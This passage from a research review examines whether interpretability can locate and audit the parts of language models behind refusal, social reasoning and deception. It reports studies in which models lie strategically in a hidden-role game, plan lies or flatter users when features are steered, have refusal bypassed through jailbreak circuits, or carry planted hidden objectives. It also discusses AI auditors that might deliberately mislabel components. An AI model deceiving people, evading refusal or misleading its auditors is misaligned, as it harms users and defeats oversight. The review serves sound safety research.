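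Medical and legal requests were harder to separate. Some edits removed about 10% of all rows to make the model refuse these requests, and its mathematics score fell to about zero. The rows for medical and legal requests also overlapped little with those for hate and crime. A search that treats refusal as one behaviour could therefore miss parts that matter only for certain subjects.

### How far the searches agree

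Two searches can both find components that control refusal and still select very different ones. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both increased refusal, but the top 1% of rows they selected overlapped by only 3% to 6%.

Repeating a single method can also give different results. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched three models that had completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Circuits from independent searches of the same version of Llama-3-8B overlapped by 26% on average, counting shared units as a fraction of all the units in either circuit. Two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.4%, so the overlap is far above chance. But reading two of these circuits would still mean reading about 1.6 times as many units as reading one.

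Chu and colleagues found much higher agreement when they repeated their search on random samples of 80% of their prompts. Average overlap ranged across models from 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads and from 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons. Their method ranks components by a fixed formula, whereas Yu and colleagues train a mask that can converge to different solutions. This consistency is useful, but the audit of scoring methods shows that a method can consistently select the wrong components.

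Studies measure refusal mechanisms in different units, so the reported sizes are hard to compare. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) used whole attention layers and whole neuron layers as units in four models. They identified the refusal signal at one layer, then looked for the earlier layers that produce it. Suppressing the signal in 28% to 48% of those layers had 88% to 101% of the effect of suppressing it directly.

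| Search | Unit | Size of the part | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeSeek*, Llama | Heads and neurons | 3.03% and 0.79% | Removal ends most refusals |
| Yu and colleagues | Outputs of matrices in neuron layers | 0.74% to 0.80% | Part refuses on its own |
| Eswar and colleagues, hate and crime | Rows of weight matrices | 1% to 2% | Removal increases refusals |
| Siu and colleagues | Whole attention or neuron layers | 28% to 48% of earlier layers | Suppressing the signal there prevents most refusals |

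The largest percentage in the table represents only 10 to 13 units, but each is an entire layer that may contain thousands of neurons. The smallest percentages represent thousands of units. In *SafeSeek*, the choice of unit also changed the result for Llama. Removing 8.89% of the heads raised the rate of harmful answers to 60%, whereas removing 0.32% of the neurons raised it to 96%. Someone who searched only the heads would conclude that refusal is less separable than it is.

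The parts that Eswar and colleagues found also have a different role. Removing them makes the model refuse more, so they may normally promote compliance. The four measurements in the table are therefore not all of the same mechanism.

Results carry over well to unfamiliar harmful prompts. *SafeSeek*'s removals worked on AgentHarm, and the edits for hate and crime made models refuse 76% to 98% of requests in a separate benchmark. The poor results on harmless prompts that look harmful suggest that the located parts affect how readily a model refuses more than how accurately it judges harm.

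The methods carry over to other models less reliably. Integrated gradients beat relevance propagation in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models but did no better on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When Chu and colleagues strengthened the detection and refusal heads they had found in Llama-3, safe answers under one attack rose from 14% to 89%. Strengthening the safety neurons as well reduced the figure to 27%, although adding them helped in the other five models.

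Further training can also change which part a search finds. Yu and colleagues followed Llama-3-8B through the early stages of safety training. They started each search from the previous circuit, which favours overlap, but the overlap between successive circuits still fell from 98% to 78%. They also found that training only the neurons in the original circuit reduced harmful answers from about 50% to 5.5%. Training the same number of random neurons achieved much of that improvement, reducing harmful answers to about 20%.

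### A switch or the full mechanism

A component can control refusal without helping to calculate whether a request is harmful. Suppose a model calculates a harm score h for each request, a single component g copies that score, and the model refuses whenever g is above 0.5. If h is 0.9 for a request about a bomb and 0.1 for one about a carrot, the model refuses only the first. Holding g at 0 would end all refusals, and holding it at 1 would make the model refuse everything.

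An experiment on g would therefore show that it controls refusal completely. But if h is only 0.2 when someone disguises the bomb request, the model will answer it, and reading g wouldn't explain why. The error is in the calculation of h, which may involve thousands of other components. A search for the smallest set of components that controls refusal will tend to find g, because the whole calculation passes through it.

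The isolated circuits that Yu and colleagues found may be switches of this kind. They refused 100% of the harmful requests in a test, while the full models refused 48%, 35% and 16%. Like the circuit for "The princess lost", they outperform the full model, probably because they leave out components that favour other answers. The training rewarded these circuits for refusing, and the test used only harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would also have scored 100%.

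A mechanism may also control only the start of an answer. Mehrbod and colleagues found a jailbreak circuit containing 5% of Llama-2-7B-chat's edges. When they disabled it for the first token only, the refusal rate rose to as much as 80%. Disabling it for the whole answer made the model produce nonsense.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that refusal is separate from other knowledge about harm. It compares four abilities: refusing harmful requests, writing harmful answers, recognising that a request is harmful and explaining why. The weights important for each ability were largely different. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, greatly reduced its ability to write harmful answers, even when it could not refuse, but it could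 still recognise and explain harm. Impairing refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact.

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate. Some of their edited models refused even to explain why a request was harmful, but when the researchers bypassed the refusal, the explanations were largely unaffected. They also found that refusal depends on a short run of consecutive layers, while writing harmful answers involves more of the network. The weights they removed are necessary for writing harmful answers but not sufficient, because the model collapses if all the other weights are set to zero. An audit of those weights would therefore cover only part of the mechanism for writing harmful answers.

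Measurements of activity also show that models represent harm separately from refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that information about harm was clearest in the middle layers of a multilingual model, while the change that accompanies refusal was largest in late layers and had a direction nearly unrelated to that of the harm information. *Minionese* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. In that case, an auditor who monitored only the refusal signal would miss the representation of harm.

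The detection heads in the three-stage account are closer to the calculation of h, but Chu and colleagues selected them for their attention to a single harmful word. Many requests are harmful because of their context or purpose, and this search would miss components that recognise harm only from the request as a whole.

Models may differ in how much of the network contributes to the judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal with moral judgement in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by copying increasing amounts of moral information between matched requests. Moral judgement kept changing as more information was copied, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after a single direction that represents harm. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral information. Removing the refusal signal reduced refusals from 25%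 to zero but lowered the moral judgement score only from 0.75 to 0.73.

This causal evidence comes from 42 pairs of requests in one model. A less extensive comparison suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depends on broader moral information. If so, the relevant part would have to include more of the network. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, this reasoning could move the decision towards or away from refusal. An audit of that model would also have to explain how it produces the reasoning, because a correctly working switch will still give the wrong answer if the reasoning about the request is wrong.

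## What searches for social reasoning and deception have found

Models learn most of their refusal behaviour late in training, but they learn social reasoning from ordinary text, along with everything else. An auditor might target social reasoning because a model may be unable to manipulate people without modelling them. This works only if the components that model people form a part of the network small enough to read and distinct enough to find.

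### The false-belief task

Most searches use the false-belief task, whose classic version is the story about Sally's marble. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which Tom drops his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The right answer to where Tom will look first is "bowl".

A control story has the same structure but no mistaken person. A transit agency prints a bus schedule and later changes a departure time, and the question is what the printed schedule shows. Both stories contain an outdated record, but only Tom's is a belief. If a component matters for answering the question about Tom's keys but not the one about the schedule, that is some evidence that it represents minds.

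Success on a standard theory-of-mind task is weak evidence of a general ability, because similar stories are common in training text and small changes to a story can make a model fail. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites an experiment in which two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, scored 9% and 0% on stories chosen to be difficult. A part of a network found using standard stories may therefore explain only how the model handles a familiar kind of story.

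### One weight in a hundred thousand

In August 2025, Yuheng Wu and colleagues published a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that identified the smallest part of a network anyone has linked to theory of mind. *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025) describes their search for individual weights.

The researchers first mapped how important each of a model's weights was for false-belief questions by estimating how much a slight change in the weight would affect performance. They then made a second map for general text prediction. Subtracting the second map from the first left a small set of weights that mattered mainly for the false-belief questions.

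When the researchers altered these weights, several models became much worse at theory-of-mind questions. The set was as small as 0.001% of a model's weights, which would be 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Altering the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

However, the models also became worse at locating information in a longer text and at understanding language in general. The researchers traced this damage to rotary position embedding, the method many models use to represent word order. It rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on the token's position, with different numbers rotating at different speeds. The sensitive weights corresponded to the speeds the models relied on most.

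Altering the weights also disrupted attention. Many models direct a lot of attention to the first token of a text, which serves as a stable anchor. After the change, attention scattered to irrelevant tokens such as punctuation marks.

A skill can therefore depend on weights that contain nothing specific to it. To answer the question about Tom, a model has to find "bowl" in the story, so it will fail if it can no longer track word positions.

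Subtracting the weights needed for general text doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a weight has an importance of 9 for false-belief questions, 9 for finding a name in a long list and 1 for ordinary text. The subtraction keeps this weight because predicting ordinary text seldom requires such a precise search. The weight will look specific to theory of mind unless researchers also measure its importance on the list task.

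The comparison with random weights is also unhelpful, because most weights in a large model have little effect. Altering a random set will therefore look harmless compared with altering any set that researchers chose for its sensitivity. A better control would be to repeat the procedure with stories about out-of-date schedules, then check whether altering the resulting weights leaves false-belief answers intact.

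Petrova adds that the researchers did not find the same sparse pattern in a model that represents word order differently. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the pattern is a feature of the position mechanism. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, gave a similar interpretation in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release, saying that models form internal "beliefs" using "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words".

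The 0.001% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much an auditor would have to read. It is the share of weights that can break theory of mind when altered, and the experiment did not test whether those weights could perform the task with the others ablated. An auditor who read them might learn how the model tracks word order, but probably not how it handles someone's mistaken belief.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

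Sahin and colleagues looked for the attention heads that produce the answer, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They wrote pairs of stories and copied one head's output at the last token from one story into the other. In some pairs, the character saw the object move in one story and missed the move in the other, but the correct answer stayed the same. In other pairs, the correct answer changed, but the character's belief was out of date in both stories or in neither.

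These comparisons identified two largely separate groups of heads. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, responds when the character's belief differs from the world. The other, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. When both the answer and whether the belief matched the world changed, the effects of the model's 1,920 heads closely matched the sum of their effects in the two separate comparisons, with a correlation of 0.98. A similar pattern appeared in Gemma-2-27B.

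The researchers then replaced the belief with a non-mental record. In one version, a photograph shows where an object used to be. In another, a Python program copies a list before changing the original, so the copy keeps the old value. The control program instead gives the same list a second name, so both names refer to the changed list.

Mostly the same heads detected the divergence in all three tasks. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code.

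To test whether the heads also carry the same signal, the researchers selected 22 that respond to divergence in belief stories. For each task, they measured how the heads' outputs differ between prompts with and without a divergence, then added that difference to the outputs on other prompts. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the effect of the task's own signal.

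| Source of the signal | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The signal from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from beliefs did. Transfer to and from code was usually weaker, so the three signals are not identical. But shuffling the signals among the heads almost eliminated the effect, which is good evidence that the heads share more than a general sensitivity to interference.

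The signal seems to work as a pointer. Sahin and colleagues removed the difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the residual stream just before most of the retrieval heads. Those heads then attended more to the object's current location than to its old one. Adding the difference to true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

This mechanism uses only 22 heads, about 1% of the model's total, but most of it is not specific to reasoning about minds. The human brain appears to work differently. Sahin and colleagues note that the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. They leave open whether the model also has computations that apply only to beliefs.

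In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied three models with about 7 billion parameters each. In a typical prompt, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. They trained a search to find a few directions in the model's activity that control the answer. Copying the activity along those directions from a prompt about a different colour changes the answer to that colour.

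One set of directions, called a slot, holds the colour. Directions found with questions about Anna's belief changed answers about reality almost as strongly, so the slot isn't specific to beliefs. A second set, called a router, selects either Anna's belief or reality at the point where the model answers the question. The directions that select belief are nearly perpendicular to those that select reality. Copying the router directions from another prompt switches which of the two colours the model reports, without bringing in that prompt's colour.

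The model also uses the slot for beliefs it has to infer. For example, if Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but did not see Ben repaint it red, Carol still thinks it is blue. Steele and colleagues attribute this inference to a mechanism from an earlier study, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, in which the model goes back to the action the character observed. When the researchers changed whom Carol had seen, the answer changed 99% of the time.

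The router is the better candidate for something specific to beliefs. However, Steele and colleagues say that a companion paper finds the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and statements about other times. Their tests also cover only a few sentence templates, nearly all about colours. The router is a direction in activity rather than a small set of components, and many heads and neurons may contribute to it. An auditor would still have to find out what determines the router's setting.

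### Tests borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists locate the brain regions involved in theory of mind by comparing activity during false-belief stories with activity during stories about false photographs. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied this method to 11 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten stories of each kind and measured the individual numbers, or units, that each layer passes on. They then zeroed the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the false-belief stories relative to the photograph stories.

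Setting the theory-of-mind units to zero lowered accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks no more than setting random units or the least responsive units to zero. Zeroing units located with arithmetic problems lowered accuracy more on all three benchmarks. The method therefore failed to find a part of the network that theory of mind depends on more than other parts.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried again with 1,400 stories, most of them modelled on materials that had worked in brain-imaging studies. They also asked the broader question of whether models use different mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (the functional specialisation hypothesis) or whether the two abilities share much of the same mechanism (the functional integration hypothesis). Pragmatic reasoning is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint.

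The researchers first tested 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on theory of mind tended to do well on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its score on general language tests did. This fits the idea that the two abilities are integrated, but both scores could reflect a more general ability that those language tests don't measure.

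The second experiment tested causation in 20 models. For each unit, the researchers compared activity on stories that require theory of mind with activity on control stories. They then set the most responsive units, up to 1% of the total, to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of the least responsive units.

Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control ablation did. It caused no clear loss on general language tests. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that the two abilities are integrated.

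The effect is small, however. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25, but the difference from the control ablation was 0.06. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from setting so many units to zero, whichever units they are. The data also did not clearly show that the ablation harmed pragmatics more than general language.

The result also depended on which stories the researchers used to find the units. Units found with false beliefs, or with beliefs about other players in economic games, had a larger effect than the control units. Units found with stories about communicative intent did not, although those stories are the closest to pragmatics. In further tests, ablating some of the theory-of-mind units did about as much damage to entity tracking, which is keeping track of where each object is. The shared mechanism may therefore be object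 tracking, with no special role for mental states.

The findings about photographs suggest one reason these searches give weak results. Comparing beliefs with photographs cancels out whatever the model uses for both, and Sahin and colleagues found that this includes the heads that detect divergence. The remaining difference could come from a small mechanism specific to beliefs, or only from the difference between text about people and text about objects. Searches with the larger set of stories did find units with a slightly greater effect, so a belief-specific mechanism may exist. But an auditor who examined only those units would miss most of the mechanism the model uses to answer the question.

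### Features labelled as deception

An auditor can also use sparse autoencoders to search a model's features for one whose label mentions deception. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found features for manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns and sycophantic praise, among many others.

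Strengthening these features changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. With the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activity, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally replied that the saying was old, but with the sycophantic praise feature at five times its maximum, it called the user an unmatched genius.

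Strengthening certain features could also make the model's answers more honest. When a user told the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although this is impossible for a model of this kind. When a feature for internal conflict was strengthened, the model gave the word and said it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

These experiments show what the features can cause, but not what they do when the model lies without intervention. The texts that activate them most are about deception, such as dialogue in which characters wait for revenge, or complaints about companies that attract customers and then exploit them. A feature that represents betrayal as a subject might stay inactive while a model betrays someone. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying,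 and they describe the features only as plausibly useful for safety.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, checked whether such features are active during lies. They adapted a party game in which one player is secretly the leader of the opposing team. The model plays this role, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It will probably lose if it answers truthfully. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, although some had only two trials.

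The researchers examined features from a public set for Google's Gemma models, with labels that a language model had written. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

They then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning its deception-related features down as far as possible. They tried this with more than 100 features, but the model kept claiming to be on the other team. Turning the features up didn't stop the lies either. When they used the same tool to turn down features related to bananas, the model did stop mentioning them, so the tool could control a topic even though it couldn't control lying.

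DeLeeuw and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Smith and colleagues' doubt about role-play also applies to this game, since a model may represent a false statement in a game as a legitimate move. Features for betrayal might then not activate. The result is still a serious problem for an auditor who relies on labels, because a model that lied strategically in real use might represent its lies the same way.

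Features can also be chosen by their activity instead of their labels. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered an opportunity for insider trading. The overall pattern of feature activity separated answers that made the trade from refusals. However, the features that differed most concerned subjects such as securities regulation, trading transactions and quantities in structured data. They might separate any answer that makes a trade from one that doesn't, whether or not deception is involved.

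*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's activity under instructions to answer truthfully and instructions to deceive. In each layer, it selected the two features whose activity differed most. One feature in layer 16 was active almost only under truthful instructions, and one in layer 32 was active mainly under deceptive ones. The difference is very clear, but the features could represent the instruction itself, so they might not activate when a model lies without being told to.

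Researchers can also choose features by their effect. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used prompts in which a model either reveals a secret key or withholds it, and counted withholding as deception. It strengthened or reversed features and kept the 112 that changed the outcome on at least one prompt.

Like the search for sensitive weights, this procedure can find features that change an answer without representing deception. A model can also withhold a key without deceiving anyone, by refusing to share it. The changes to the features were also large enough that they could alter an answer by disrupting the model. For example, strengthening a feature with an activity of 1 raised its activity to 6, and reversing the feature lowered its activity to −4, although transcoder features are normally never negative.

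Features also seem to offer little advantage for detecting deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes on one layer of Gemma-2-27B, using either the layer's full activity or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Probes using the features generally did about as well as those using the full activity, or slightly worse, except in some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm. The result covers only one layer, but it gives no sign that the autoencoder had separated deception from everything else.

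### One part or several

False beliefs are only a small part of social reasoning. The nine social tasks that Han and colleagues studied also required models to infer emotions, goals and social roles, and to judge whether behaviour was moral or appropriate. For all 46 tasks in their study, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons in each of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. That was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

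While the model performed one task, they then replaced the values of the neurons important for a different task with values from a prompt that had a different correct answer. The table shows how many neurons the tasks shared, as a percentage of those important for either, and how far accuracy fell.

| Type of reasoning | Overlap with tasks of the same type | Overlap with other tasks | Fall in accuracy, same type | Fall in accuracy, other types |
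|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Social tasks have more in common with one another than with other tasks, but they form the least unified group. Social reasoning was also the only type for which the difference between the two drops in accuracy was not statistically significant. With an overlap of 8.6%, two social tasks together involve about 84% more neurons than one.

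Disturbing the neurons for one social task had only a modest effect on the others, which is hard to explain if all nine depend on a single part of the network. Low overlap between the tasks' neurons would not by itself rule out a shared part.

The evidence suggests that social reasoning relies on several overlapping mechanisms rather than a single part of the network, and many of these mechanisms also serve other purposes. The best-understood one answers false-belief questions using a small group of attention heads that also handle photographs and code. Its answers also depend on general abilities such as tracking word order. Inferring an emotion or judging a social norm seems to use mostly different neurons.

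The evidence on deception is weaker. None of these searches found a set of components that is both reliably active when a model lies on its own initiative and necessary for the lie.

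## Reading the part, and how the cost grows with its size

Once tests show that a behaviour depends on the located part, the auditor labels the part's nodes and traces its edges. The resulting description should predict what the model will do on new inputs, and the auditor can test those predictions on the full model.

### A circuit that counts brackets

Gao and colleagues did all of this for a circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges in one of their weight-sparse models. In Python, a simple list ends with one closing bracket, while a list inside another list can end with two. The model has to predict whether one or two brackets come next. The circuit works in three steps.

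1. Each opening bracket writes a signal into the residual stream.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives every token about the same attention, so it averages this signal over the whole text so far. The average serves as a measure of how deeply the lists are nested.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. Above the threshold, it writes a signal that makes the model predict two closing brackets. Below it, the model predicts one.

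If b of the n tokens so far are opening brackets, the average is proportional to b/n. This is a poor way to count brackets, because the average also depends on the length of the text. The table shows what the description predicts if the average is exactly b/n and the threshold is 0.15, a value chosen for illustration.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted closing brackets | Correct number |
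|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |

Gao and colleagues tried the attacks in the last two rows, and both worked. Long lists fooled the full model as well as the isolated circuit, and its errors followed the fall in the averaged signal. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability.

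The ordinary test prompts did not reveal these failures. The researchers found them by reading the averaging step and asking when an average would mislead, and an auditor would hope to find dangerous behaviour in the same way. The dense models may count brackets by averaging too, but their result is weaker evidence of how they work, because they could fail on long lists for some other reason.

The channels in even this small circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out another 59 units with 1,217 connections of their own. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They are "reasonably confident" that the description is right for the lists in their task, but they doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

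### From ten edges to ten million

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit, including removing unnecessary nodes and checking the labels with activation patching. They chose circuits that looked simple, so ten edges a day is a generous estimate of how fast an auditor could work.

The table applies that rate to an illustrative model with a trillion weights, counting 250 working days in a year.

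| Share of the model | Weights | Researcher-days | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 billion | 1 billion | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 1 million | 4,000 |
| 0.0000025% | 25,000 | 2,500 | 10 |

Researchers have located some refusal circuits that contain around 1% of a model's units, and have linked as little as 0.001% of a model's weights to theory of mind. The last row is the share that a team of ten could read in a year, about one weight in 40 million.

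This calculation treats a weight in a dense model as equivalent to an edge in a sparse one, but an edge can be more informative. It can represent a whole step in a procedure, such as passing on the type of quotation mark. A dense model may spread that step over thousands of weights, and nobody could read those weights at ten a day.

On the other hand, an auditor who found better units would have fewer to read. If the sixteenfold difference between dense and sparse circuits held here, the 10 million weights in the table would correspond to 625,000 edges, or 250 researcher-years of work. But the sixteenfold difference was measured in small models on simple tasks. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and they accept that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

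Repeated patterns could reduce the work much further. Olah points out that features in image networks often form families, whose members do the same job with one thing changed, such as the angle of the line they detect. The connections between families follow the same pattern. Language models seem to have some families too, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. If one description covered 1,000 edges, 10 million edges would need 10,000 descriptions, which would take one researcher four years at ten a day. The auditor would still have to check that every edge fits its description, because the exceptions might be the edges that matter for safety.

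The work could also grow faster than the number of edges, because an auditor has to study nodes in combination to account for cancellation and backups. Ten nodes form 45 pairs, while 10,000 nodes form about 50 million.

With attribution graphs, the amount of work depends instead on the number of prompts. Researchers at Anthropic needed a few hours to understand the circuits they found, even for prompts of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) says that labelling one graph by hand takes one to two hours. At two hours each, 10,000 short prompts would take ten researcher-years. A single answer from a model that reasons in writing can run to thousands of words, and a conversation in which a model manipulates someone could be even longer.

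### Having AI systems write the labels

AI systems can label components cheaply. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports a cost of $0.006 per feature with a small model and less than $0.13 with the most capable ones. That includes four rounds in which the agent invents test cases, records the feature's activity and revises its label. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.0235 for labelling and scoring a feature. A prompt activates features more than 4,000 times in a model with a billion weights, so labelling every occurrence separately would cost about $98. Labelling only the 100 that matter most would cost $2.35.

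Patel and colleagues automated the next step, sorting the features in an attribution graph into groups with a shared meaning. A language model labels each feature, then sorts the labels. This costs about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for one with 585 features.

They compared the results with 15 graphs whose features people had grouped by hand. Another language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 83% with AI groups of similar size. This test measures how coherent a group is, but not whether the group does what its label suggests. On 100 questions about capital cities, the method found the intermediate step, such as "Texas", 97 times, and suppressing the groups for that step made the right answer less likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show how the model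 calculates.

One reason for coarse labels is that the method ignores where each feature is and what it connects to. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this information. For each neuron, it calculates which words in the prompt activated the neuron and which answers the neuron promotes, then groups neurons that match on both. It scores a label by how well a language model can use the label to predict those two patterns. On eight groups from the capital-cities circuit, human and AI labels predicted the inputs about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The AI labels predicted effects on the answer better, at 0.81 against 0.65. *ADAG* also found groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed to harmful medical advice and that researchers could use to steer the model.

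### Having AI systems test the labels

An audit also needs evidence that a label describes what a component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent that observes a component, proposes a role for it, and designs and runs an intervention to test the proposal. They tested it on 84 circuits in small networks that researchers had built from known programs, so the right explanations were available. The agent identified the overall task in 25% to 83% of the circuits, depending on the language model it used. With the three strongest models, it cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit.

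Those three models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they were less reliable at testing those roles. Some experiments checked only part of a claim, and others failed because of programming errors. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models will probably make fewer programming errors, but a badly chosen experiment is harder to notice than a programming error because it still produces a result.

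Khan and colleagues also tested the agent on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and two partly correctly. In one case, it guessed that an attention head carried the third number to the end of the prompt, then found that removing the head changed nothing. It then did the kind of follow-up an auditor would need, and showed that the head was a backup that mattered once two stronger heads were removed.

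Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only one of the ten correctly and got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. It had given the best explanations of the small networks, so good results on small circuits with known answers may be a poor guide to which agent an auditor should trust on a real model.

Comparing agents with human experts can mislead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six circuits with published explanations by researchers, and the agent's explanations looked competitive with theirs. But the agent's language model seemed to have memorised at least one of the published results, and it could guess others without doing the experiments. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token,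 but that token received the most attention in only 42% of the cases Haklay and colleagues checked.

Khan and colleagues report prices that work out at $0.21 to $0.91 per component, so explaining and testing 10 million components would cost roughly $2 million to $9 million. That is far less than 4,000 researcher-years would cost, though the real figure would probably be higher because larger models take longer to run. Reliability is the harder problem. If an agent gave a fully correct explanation for eight components in ten, as Claude did for Llama, two million explanations would be wrong or incomplete.

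In 2023, Olah also questioned whether auditors should trust AI systems to help them audit other AI systems. There may be ways around this problem, but Olah expects many of them to make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. Olah therefore prefers that people do the analysis where possible. As a compromise, AI could speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

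Checking a random sample of labels would only partly address this. If an auditor checked 300 and found no errors, up to about 1% of all the labels could still be wrong, or nearly 100,000 out of 10 million. A sample would also be unlikely to catch a system that deliberately mislabelled only a few components.

### Reusing labels on new models

Labels would be more useful if they carried over from one model to the next. Olah uses the term "universality" for the recurrence of the same features in different networks, and notes that many features of image networks recur in this way. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, July 2026) uses this idea to build a library of features that an auditor labels once and then applies to new models.

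They train one set of 65,536 features on the activity of four language models at the same time. To add a new model, they run all five models on the same text. If z lists the activities of the library's features and h is the new model's activity, they fit a matrix D so that Dz is as close as possible to h. The columns of D show how strongly each labelled feature corresponds to something in the new model. The difference,

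r = h − Dz,

is the activity that the library cannot explain. A separate sparse autoencoder then looks for features in r, which the auditor has to label from scratch.

To test the method, Wu and Che gave each version of Mistral and Qwen one of three hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, or advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features in r by how much more active each feature was in conversations that showed the objective than in ones that didn't. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six reported runs. On Mistral, the best related feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a method that compares two models. Suppressing the top six features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

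However, the library left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activity unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's. The autoencoders for the unexplained activity had 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, so each new model still requires a lot of labelling.

The activities in z also come entirely from the four reference models. An active feature shows that those models respond to the text in a certain way, but the new model may not respond that way. If all four share a harmful behavior, its features will be in the library and look normal. To find out whether a new model manipulates people, an auditor would have to be sure that the reference models don't.

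### Audits of models with planted problems

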